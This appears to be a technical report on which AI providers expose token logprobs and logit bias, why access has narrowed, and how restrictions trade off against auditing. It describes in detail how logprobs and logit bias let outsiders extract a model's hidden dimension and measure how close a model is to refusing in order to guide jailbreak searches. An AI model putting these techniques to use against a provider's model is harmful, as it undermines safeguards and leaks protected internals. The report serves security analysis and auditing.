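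Giving logprobs only to auditors is much less suitable for checking whether a provider still serves the model that auditors tested. Logprob tracking lets any customer with access to logprobs do this for a few cents a year. With auditor-only access, the provider would know which accounts belonged to auditors and could keep serving them the approved version while changing the one that everyone else used. Auditors who use ordinary customer accounts are harder to single out. Auditors could also publish the logprobs they recorded during an audit so that customers could look for later changes, but customers would need access to logprobs to make the comparison.

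Text-based monitoring with the border inputs described earlier would make up for part of this loss on most endpoints. But the public still could not measure how close a model came to refusing a particular request, and independent researchers without a contract would have to go back to counting responses.

A provider could give auditors detailed access and give everyone else a short list of logprobs without a usable logit bias. This would preserve public monitoring and make it much harder to extract the model's hidden dimension. But attackers would still see how close their attempts came to working, so the compromise best suits services that do not rely on the model's own refusals to prevent serious harm.

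## What do providers expose, and why?

Access to the logprobs of closed models has narrowed since 2023. OpenAI's newest flagship models don't return them, and Anthropic's Claude models never have. OpenAI still returns logprobs for some of its cheaper models, but only when the customer turns reasoning off. Providers have said little about why, so most explanations of their motives are inferences.

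### How access narrowed

In 2023, OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for the text of the prompt. Until then, a customer could write their own response after a request and get the probability of every token in it from a single query. This made it easy to measure the probability of a whole refusal sentence, even one the model almost never writes. OpenAI now returns logprobs only for output tokens, so a customer sees a token's probability only if the model writes that token or it is among the most likely alternatives.

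Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their extraction method before publishing it, and in 2024 both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI kept logit bias but stopped it from affecting the returned logprobs, so customers can no longer use it to bring a missing refusal token into the list. Google's change is less well documented.

Reasoning models brought a broader restriction. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. One user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that logprobs have been unavailable for every OpenAI reasoning model since then. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, lists logprobs and logit bias as unsupported by reasoning models. Customers who requested logprobs from the original GPT-5 got an error message saying that reasoning models did not support them.

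GPT-5.1 and later versions let customers turn reasoning off, and logprobs became available again in that mode. Users compared four of these models in another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* All four returned the logprob of each token they wrote. GPT-5.1 also listed up to five likely tokens at each position, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when users asked for two or more likely tokens. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, so the errors were probably faults rather than a policy.

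OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting logprobs unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra does not have that setting, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that the model does not support logprobs. GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September 2026, has the setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, does not, so customers who upgraded lost access to logprobs.

According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject the "none" setting. If the GPT-6 rule still applies, neither model returns logprobs.

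### What each provider returns in late 2026

The evidence is recent for OpenAI but older for the other providers, so the last column gives its date.

| Provider | Models | Logprobs per token | Logit bias | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | None (inferred) | Unconfirmed | Late 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Unconfirmed | Late 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20, with reasoning off | Unconfirmed | Late 2026 |
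| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o | Up to 20 | Allowed, but does not affect logprobs | 2026 |
| Google | Gemini, before Gemini 4 | Up to 20 | Unconfirmed | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude | None | Unconfirmed | April 2026 |
| xAI | All models on OpenRouter | 8 | Unconfirmed | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20 | Unconfirmed | 2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Available, number unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | May 2026 |

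The figures for Google and Anthropic come from Liu and colleagues and predate Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. An article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly says that Anthropic has never provided logprobs, so Claude Fable 5.2 very probably returns none. Gemini 4 is harder to judge because OpenAI returned 20 logprobs for GPT-4o but none for the reasoning models that followed, and Google could have made a similar change.

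OpenAI is also retiring many of the older models that returned logprobs. It has scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which researchers used for much of the work on extraction and jailbreaks, to shut down on 23 October 2026. It has not announced a date for GPT-4.1 or the later versions of GPT-4o.

These restrictions determine which models' safety training outsiders can study through probabilities. Outsiders cannot use first-token logprobs to find the refusal boundary of GPT-6 Astra. They can try this on GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, but Luna's default reasoning effort is medium, so the results might not describe the model as most customers use it.

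### One logprob or twenty?

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what providers usually return. In May, *Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues) described lists of likely tokens as a practical feature of many modern interfaces, citing documentation from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July, Ellis and colleagues wrote that most commercial providers show only the chosen token's logprob and no longer let customers bias logits.

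The documentation and surveys support Lu and colleagues on this point. OpenAI's limit is still 20 for models that return logprobs, and Liu and colleagues give the same limit for Gemini. Ellis and colleagues base their statement partly on Carlini and colleagues' 2024 paper, which cannot show what providers offered two years later. They also cite Chauvin and colleagues, who found lists of 5, 8 or 20 tokens in 2025.

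Providers generally return either no logprobs or a list of at least five. For a time, though, some customers saw only one, because GPT-5.2 and its successors gave errors for longer lists. Ellis and colleagues are closer to the truth about logit bias, because OpenAI's logit bias setting no longer changes the logprobs that customers receive.

The mistake does not invalidate their method for estimating the hidden dimension. The method needs only one logprob per token, so it would also work where a provider returns more, but not on GPT-6 Astra, which returns none.

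Lu and colleagues are also too optimistic about how many logprobs providers expose. They use the lists to check whether a commercial service runs a copy of a protected model, but their detector needs 40 logprobs per token, twice OpenAI's limit. They acknowledge that shorter lists need further study and that their check is not feasible on a service that returns only text.

### Why the service matters as well as the model

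The broadest count of logprob support covers OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to the 813 endpoints they found there and got a valid response from 710. When they repeated the request and asked for logprobs, 164 of those 710 endpoints (23%) returned them.

That percentage is weak evidence about closed models in particular, because several companies may host the same open model, and each of their endpoints counts separately. The 164 endpoints included every available xAI model and several from OpenAI, but also open models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

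Azure and Fireworks returned 5 logprobs, xAI returned 8, and the other providers returned 20. A customer who uses an OpenAI model through Azure may therefore get a quarter as many as one who goes directly to OpenAI, and the shorter list is more likely to leave out a refusal opening.

A provider may expose a model's logprobs through one interface but not another, so an error from one does not prove that they are unavailable everywhere. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through an OpenAI-compatible interface. A reply confirmed that this interface did not support them. Yet Kainan and Zychlinski obtained 20 logprobs per token from the same model for their experiment on recognising refusals.

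Output settings can also make logprobs disappear. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a customer reports that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs for nine tokens when asked for a short reply, but returned an empty list when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs in that format.

Chauvin and colleagues also observed that, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began rejecting requests that limited the output to fewer than 16 tokens. Requests for a single token still worked on OpenAI's own interface. The researchers saw the change in requests that asked for logprobs and do not say whether it affected other requests.

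The new minimum made it more expensive to track a model with one-token responses, but not by much. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues use, hourly checks would cost about $1.70 a year instead of $0.14. If the minimum was meant to discourage monitoring, it was a weak deterrent, but there may have been an unrelated technical reason for it.

### Reasons that providers have given

OpenAI's documentation gives no reason for its rule on reasoning models. The rule also covers temperature and a related setting that limits which tokens the software can draw, so OpenAI may have been restricting control over reasoning models in general rather than targeting logprobs.

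Providers can return logprobs for models that reason before answering. Chauvin and colleagues recorded them from two such models, xAI's Grok 4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by the company Crusoe. A provider can return logprobs for the visible answer while keeping the reasoning hidden.

OpenAI has been more explicit about distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Its reasoning models produce encrypted records of their reasoning, which customers can send back so the model can continue where it stopped. OpenAI removes these records when a customer switches to a different model family, moves to a less capable model or changes organisation partway through a conversation. It calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation".

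From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also removes the reasoning records if the customer edits the earlier conversation or changes the end-user identifier. This clearly shows that OpenAI takes distillation seriously enough to restrict its interface. However, the safeguard applies to reasoning records, and OpenAI does not mention logprobs when explaining it.

### Reasons that others infer

The O'Reilly article attributes the absence of logprobs to distillation. This is plausible because logprobs contain more information than the text. Someone copying the earlier four-token toy model would learn from one response only that it wrote "Sure". Two logprobs would also show that "Sure" had a probability of 64% and "Yes" 24%. Estimating the probability of "Sure" from text alone to within about five percentage points would take about 100 responses.

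This could explain why OpenAI withholds logprobs from its most capable models, which are presumably the most attractive to copy, but allows them on GPT-6 Luna. But the rule about reasoning explains the same pattern, and some distillation is possible with text alone. According to the article, training on the probabilities of only the most likely tokens is possible but not ideal.

Protecting trade secrets is the best-supported explanation for the 2024 changes. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold two of the hidden dimensions they had found, and it separated the two features their method combined. Ellis and colleagues also connect the restrictions to the extraction research, though in one place they say only that the restrictions were "perhaps" a response to it. Trade secrecy is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI withholds even short lists of token probabilities for reasoning models,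 since the original extraction method also needed logit bias.

Providers might withhold logprobs even for the visible answer to protect the model's hidden reasoning. Nazir and colleagues reconstructed hidden prompts for an open model from the probabilities of its response. Reasoning also comes before the answer, so a similar method might recover some of it. This would be difficult because reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and a top-20 list is much shorter than the logprob vectors Nazir and colleagues used.

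The evidence that providers restrict logprobs for engineering reasons is mixed. Calculating logprobs takes almost no extra work, because the software already needs the probabilities to choose a token, and the O'Reilly article says that showing them would cost almost nothing. Maintaining the feature is harder, because each new model or output format has to support it, and the server errors and empty lists that OpenAI's customers reported suggest that logprobs can conflict with other features. One user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* speculates, without evidence, that OpenAI ran a separate calculation to hide information about special tokens and then abandoned it.

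Finally, providers may withhold logprobs to make jailbreaks harder, though none appears to have publicly given that as its reason. OpenAI's change to logit bias stopped two known attacks, but that could have been a side effect of protecting the model's architecture.

### What customers lose

The most common use that customers describe is confidence scoring. A company might have a model sort messages into "billing" and "technical". If the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.98, the company can process the message automatically. If it gives "billing" 0.52 and "technical" 0.46, the company can ask a person to check. The company couldn't distinguish these cases from the text alone, because the model's output is "billing" in both.

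This works only if the probabilities reflect how often the model is right, so customers need to test them on examples with known answers. Even then, a list of 20 may be too short for a task with many categories, as the O'Reilly article points out.

One customer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had used logprobs to judge answers that a model based on retrieved documents. The customer had to remove this check when moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, and asked other developers for an alternative. Repeating each request and comparing the answers would give some of the same information at several times the cost.

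Lu and colleagues argue that a company that disabled logprobs would lose customers because common tools depend on them. OpenAI released its flagship models without logprobs, which suggests that this pressure is weaker than Lu and colleagues expect, at least for a provider whose models are in high demand. The pressure may be stronger for companies that host open models, since their customers can easily switch to another host.

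OpenAI has met part of the demand with other features. In October 2026, it introduced the Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into answers of a fixed type. This suits many classification tasks, but OpenAI's changelog does not list confidence scores among the API's features.

In June 2026, OpenAI also began letting customers request moderation scores with each response. The scores measure how problematic the request and the answer are. Because they come from a separate model, they cannot show how close the model that wrote the answer came to refusing.

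## Which restrictions stop the leaks, and what do they cost?

A provider can limit what outsiders infer by returning fewer logprobs, removing settings, altering the logprob values or monitoring how customers use them. The three inferences need very different amounts of data, so a restriction that stops one may not stop the others. A refusal score takes one list of logprobs, tracking changes takes a few lists collected over time, and measuring the hidden dimension takes millions of numbers.

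The table's baseline is an interface like OpenAI's in early 2024, which returned five logprobs and calculated them after adding the customer's logit bias. Each row shows one change to that interface.

| Restriction | Refusal boundary | Hidden dimension | Fine-tuning | Main use lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer logprobs | Still measurable | Takes more queries | Still detectable | Comparing many possible answers |
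| No logprobs | Measurable through logit bias | Takes about 15 times as many queries | Detectable from text | Confidence scores |
| No logit bias | Measurable if the opening is listed | Rough estimate at great cost | Detectable, but not through the image | Steering the output |
| Never both in one request | Still measurable | Takes about 15 times as many queries | Still detectable | Few uses |
| Strong secret noise | Distorted | Hidden in tests | Detectable if each prompt's noise stays fixed | Confidence scores |
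| Rounded logprobs | Still measurable | Probably measurable unless rounding is coarse | Small changes harder to see | Fine comparisons |
| Query limits | Still measurable | Hidden if limits are strict | Still detectable | Heavy use of logit bias |
| Detecting suspicious queries | Repeated harmful requests may stand out | Bulk collection may stand out | Occasional checks look ordinary | Some privacy |
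| Changed output layer | Still measurable | Hidden or disguised | Detectable, but the image is less useful | None, but the provider pays for it |

### Shorter lists

A shorter list is more likely to leave out a refusal opening, but a customer with a working logit bias can bring it back. Even a list of one token leaks information about the rest. Carlini and colleagues considered an interface that returns only the top token's logprob and allows only one bias, −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 leaves slightly more probability for the top token, and the size of that gain reveals the other token's probability:

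p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

Here y and y′ are the top token's logprobs without and with the bias. In the four-token toy model, biasing "Sorry" downward raises the logprob of "Sure" from −0.4402 to −0.4197, and the formula gives 0.032, the correct probability of "Sorry". The method depends on a tiny difference between y and y′, so it is less accurate than reading the token's logprob directly.

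Shorter lists of token probabilities also affect ordinary customers. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka and Garnier, 2025) used the ten most likely tokens at each position to spot false statements in a response without repeating the request. A provider that returned only five tokens per position would halve that detector's input.

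### Why logit bias leaks without logprobs

Withholding logprobs while keeping logit bias is a weak defence. At a temperature of zero, the model writes the token with the highest logit, so a customer can raise another token's bias until the model writes that token instead. In the toy model, a bias of 2.9 on "Sorry" still produces "Sure", while a bias of 3.1 produces "Sorry", so the original logit for "Sorry" must be about 3 below the one for "Sure". A customer can find a gap between 0 and 100 to within 0.01 in 14 queries by halving the range of possible values each time.

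This still lets users measure the refusal boundary, because the gap shows how much more likely the model is to start with an answer than with a particular refusal, even if one of those openings almost never appears.

If the interface also returns the top token's logprob, the customer can subtract the gap from it to get the missing token's logprob. For "Sorry", that gives −0.440 − 3 = −3.440. Nazir and colleagues say this method is feasible on OpenAI's interface, so customers can still work out the logprob of a missing refusal token even though logit bias no longer affects the logprobs OpenAI returns.

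Measuring the hidden dimension requires many more logits, so efficiency matters. Carlini and colleagues compared several methods, all of which use logit bias:

| What the interface returns | Queries per logit | Average precision in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One logprob | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only, testing one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Text only, testing many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

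Each test of a single token gives a yes-or-no answer, which is at most one bit of information. If the customer instead biases 300 tokens so that each is about equally likely to be the output, seeing which one appears gives about eight bits and shows that its biased logit is at least as high as each of the other 299. Under simplifying assumptions, Carlini and colleagues calculate that any text-only method would need at least about three queries per logit to reach the same precision.

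Raising the number of queries needed per logit from 0.25 to 3.7 makes extraction take about 15 times as many queries. An outsider would need about 93 million queries instead of 6 million to collect 5,000 logits for each of 5,000 prompts. At one dollar per million tokens and 33 tokens per query, including a hidden system prompt, the cost would rise from about $200 to $3,000, which might deter a student but not a competitor.

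Finlayson and colleagues point out that anyone could reuse a published model image, which would further reduce the number of queries needed. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a full set of logits would then take about 15,000 text-only queries instead of 370,000.

Banning the use of logit bias and logprobs in the same request has much the same effect on extraction, because an outsider can switch to the text-only method. It restricts customers less, because they can still use both features separately.

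### A leak through rounding errors

The text-only methods reveal differences between logits but not their absolute level. In October 2026, Chen and Gong showed that logit bias can reveal the level too, because computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones.

Suppose a number format can store multiples of 0.25 just below 32 but only multiples of 0.5 just above it. Two pairs of logits, 30 and 28 or 29.5 and 27.5, have the same gap and so give identical logprobs. A customer adds 2 to the first token and 4.2 to the second:

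| Original logits | After bias | After rounding | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 28 | 32 and 32.2 | 32 and 32 | First, if it wins ties |
| 29.5 and 27.5 | 31.5 and 31.7 | 31.5 and 31.75 | Second |

The token the model writes therefore distinguishes the two pairs. The same principle applies to real formats, which have much smaller gaps. If the customer knows the range two logits lie in and the logits do not vary between requests, Chen and Gong's method recovers both exactly in at most 52 one-token queries. A version that searched two possible ranges took about 118 queries on average.

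Chen and Gong demonstrated the leak on 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, running all the models and server software themselves. They did not measure how many commercial services have the same weakness. The absolute level has no effect on what a model writes, so outsiders can't learn anything about refusals from it, but it helps them reconstruct the output matrix more completely. Chen and Gong did this for a tiny model with a 512-token vocabulary.

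Fixing this leak has little effect on the model's choices. If the software subtracts the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias, both pairs in the example become 0 and −2, and a user can't tell them apart with any later query. In Chen and Gong's tests, this step removed all 2,578 differences that had revealed the level. It changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases, although it changed some when they set the bias to create a near tie.

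### What logprobs leak without logit bias

Removing logit bias is a much stronger defence against extraction. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an interface without it. But developers use logit bias to make a model follow a format, steer its writing or imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve some of its uses. A ban still reveals a little information if the provider applies it before calculating logprobs. In the toy model with a list of two, banning "Sure" brings "Well" into the list beside "Yes". A customer who could ban only a few hundred tokens would have far fewer than the thousands needed to find the hidden dimension, but might uncover a refusal opening just below the end of the list.

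In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues showed that outsiders can estimate the hidden dimension without logit bias. Their method, NightVision, uses only the logprob of the token that the model outputs. To collect many different tokens, it uses prompts such as sequences of emoji, Braille and unrelated scripts, which spread the model's probability across many possible next tokens. It sets the temperature to 2 and repeats each prompt up to a million times. It then keeps the tokens that appeared for every prompt in a large set and arranges their logprobs in a matrix. As in the earlier attacks, the matrix's singular values show roughly how many dimensions the model uses.

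Across 32 open models, the estimated dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exact for four models and within 10% for 12, but off by 49% to 64% in the hardest cases. For a model with a true dimension of 4,096, a 23% error gives an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040. Parameter counts grow roughly with the square of the dimension, so a parameter count calculated from these estimates could be 40% too low or 50% too high.

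Ellis and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters require more than 200 billion tokens, or $200,000 at one dollar per million. The median was about 400 billion tokens, or $400,000. Their largest test used roughly 40 tokens per request, and at that rate 200 billion tokens would take 5 billion requests. An outsider sending 10,000 requests a minute would need almost a year.

NightVision is not a practical threat at these prices. It would give a competitor only a rough estimate of the model's hidden dimension, and the provider would have months to notice an enormous volume of strange traffic. The largest hidden dimension in the tests was 4,096, and a larger one would generally require even more queries, though better prompts could make the method cheaper. Ellis and colleagues also describe a cheaper alternative by another researcher, which estimates a model's parameter count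 from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly and needs only its text output. NightVision matters mainly because it proves that removing logit bias does not completely hide the dimension.

A second stage of NightVision estimates the number of layers and parameters from response times. It uses only about 10 million tokens. However, its average error was about 50% on models with at least 3 billion parameters, even when the researchers gave it the true hidden dimension. They have not tested it in varied commercial settings.

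### Adding noise

A provider could add random noise to the logits so that they no longer fit in a space of *d* dimensions. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* on Mistral-7B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 4,096. They assumed that the attacker could see every logit.

Adding fresh noise to every request is a poor defence, because an attacker can repeat each prompt and average the results. About 40 repeats were enough to remove the noise. Adding the same noise to every prompt also fails, since a fixed shift adds at most one dimension. The noise has to differ between prompts but stay the same when a customer repeats one, so Boyle and colleagues generated it from a secret key and the model's internal vector.

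This design has a weakness on real services. Batching makes the arithmetic differ slightly between identical requests, so the internal vector may change too. Even a tiny change would produce completely different noise, and averaging would work again. Boyle and colleagues mention an alternative, generating the noise from the full text of the prompt, which avoids this problem.

When the researchers added noise of 0.1 to a random half of the logits, the singular values still dropped clearly at 4,096. Adding 0.5 left a visible bend, and adding 1.0 hid the dimension. But noise strong enough to block the attacks also reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57.78% to between 44.75% and 55.28%.

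Their preferred method reduced accuracy only to 56.55% and withstood every attack they tried. It transforms each logit before adding noise:

new logit = log(1 + exp(α × logit))

The provider secretly draws α between 1 and 4 for each prompt. The transformation keeps the tokens in the same order, so the model's top choices rarely change, but it distorts the tokens' probabilities. In the toy model, the transformation alone changes the probability of "Sorry" from 3.2% to 8.8% if α is 1 and to 0.03% if α is 4. On Mistral-7B, the whole defence moved about half of the total probability from some tokens to others.

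Such distortion would make refusal scores hard to interpret, but it would also ruin confidence scores. The quality tests are also weak evidence about ordinary sampling, because Boyle and colleagues generated the responses at a temperature of 0.1, where the model almost always writes its top token. A provider could avoid damaging the text by altering only the logprobs it returns, but customers would then receive numbers of little practical use.

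*Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) proposes a narrower change, raising the top token's logit to hide which tokens the model is unsure about. Performance mostly stayed within 3% of its original level. According to the paper, an attacker could get around this defence by estimating the probabilities from the results of many queries.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

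To find a hidden dimension of 4,096, an outsider needs more than 4,096 logits for each prompt. If each response lists five tokens, a provider could prevent this by allowing fewer than about 800 biased queries per prompt. Carlini and colleagues point out that the limit must not depend on the true dimension, or it would reveal that dimension. They also note that the provider would have to track every customer's queries and, because attackers can divide their work among several accounts, combine these records, which creates a privacy risk.

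Liu and colleagues recommend query limits to protect training data, likewise assuming that a provider can link queries to individuals. But query limits do almost nothing to hide refusals or fine-tuning, because scoring a refusal takes one query and checking whether the model has changed takes only a few.

A provider could also monitor queries for suspicious patterns. Someone who sends thousands of biased versions of the same meaningless prompt should be easy to notice, but Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often evaded similar detectors. A customer who sends the letter "x" once an hour would be very hard to identify. Monitoring is more promising against jailbreak searches, which may repeat recognisably harmful requests.

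### Changing the output layer

Extraction works because a model computes many logits from a much shorter vector with a single matrix multiplication. Carlini and colleagues suggest using two multiplications with a nonlinear step between them and a middle layer wider than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last multiplication alone would need more than 10 billion weights, which is more than some entire models have. Finlayson and colleagues mention more efficient designs that remove the bottleneck, but the provider would have to train a new model to use one.

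A less burdensome option is to disguise the dimension. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the output matrix of GPT-2 Small and extended each internal vector with random numbers. The additions were too small to affect the model's predictions noticeably, but they made its 768 dimensions look like 1,024. Boyle and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker might remove this disguise by averaging the responses to repeated requests, unless the provider used the same random numbers whenever a prompt was repeated.

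Customers would notice little difference under any of these restrictions. They could still read refusal scores and track changes, but auditors would find it harder or impossible to use the image as a signature.

### Protecting the architecture leaves refusals exposed

Much of the research on these defences aims to protect a model's architecture, which reveals almost nothing about its safety training. For example, OpenAI's change to logit bias for GPT-4.1 blocks the cheapest extraction method, but a customer can still read the probability of a common refusal opening from a single response. The change therefore barely hinders someone who uses that probability to guide a jailbreak search.

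To remove the refusal score as well, a provider must withhold logprobs and remove or severely limit logit bias. Outsiders would then have to go back to counting refusals, and companies would lose confidence scores and the ability to steer the output.

Withholding logprobs also ends the kind of tracking that Chauvin and colleagues ran for a few cents a year. Customers can still detect changes with the border-input method, B3IT, which needs only one-token responses. Hiding logprobs would therefore do little to conceal updates.

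### Rounding and delay as compromises

Rounding logprobs affects the three inferences unevenly. Carlini and colleagues tested a related idea by storing the weights of Llama-7B with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries. However, those experiments did not reduce the precision of the logprobs returned to customers.

Rounding each logprob to one decimal place would change its probability by at most about 5%. The logprob of "Sorry" in the toy model would become −3.4, or 3.3% instead of 3.2%. The rounding errors would be smaller than the weakest noise that Boyle and colleagues tried, which did not hide the dimension. Rounding to whole numbers would produce errors between those of their 0.5 and 1.0 noise settings, so it might hide the dimension or come close. It would still reveal a listed refusal opening's probability to within a factor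 of about 1.6, precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-hundred chance from one in a million.

Rounding would probably hurt change tracking more, because it would hide many small shifts. An outsider could partly compensate by looking for prompts whose logprobs are close to a rounding threshold, where even a small shift changes the reported number.

Delaying the release of logprobs would be a better way to hinder attackers without blocking auditors. A jailbreak search uses the result of one attempt to choose the next, so 200 successive steps with a one-day delay would take 200 days. An attacker could shorten this by testing many prompts at each step. Auditors could still measure refusal scores, and customers would learn of changes one day late. Companies could review uncertain answers afterwards but could not use confidence scores to decide immediately how to handle a message.

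Delaying the release of logprobs would do little to protect the hidden dimension, because an outsider can choose nearly all the necessary queries in advance. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Finlayson and colleagues assess delay as a defence. To test whether it slows attackers down, a controlled comparison of jailbreak searches with and without logprobs could include a third version that receives them late.
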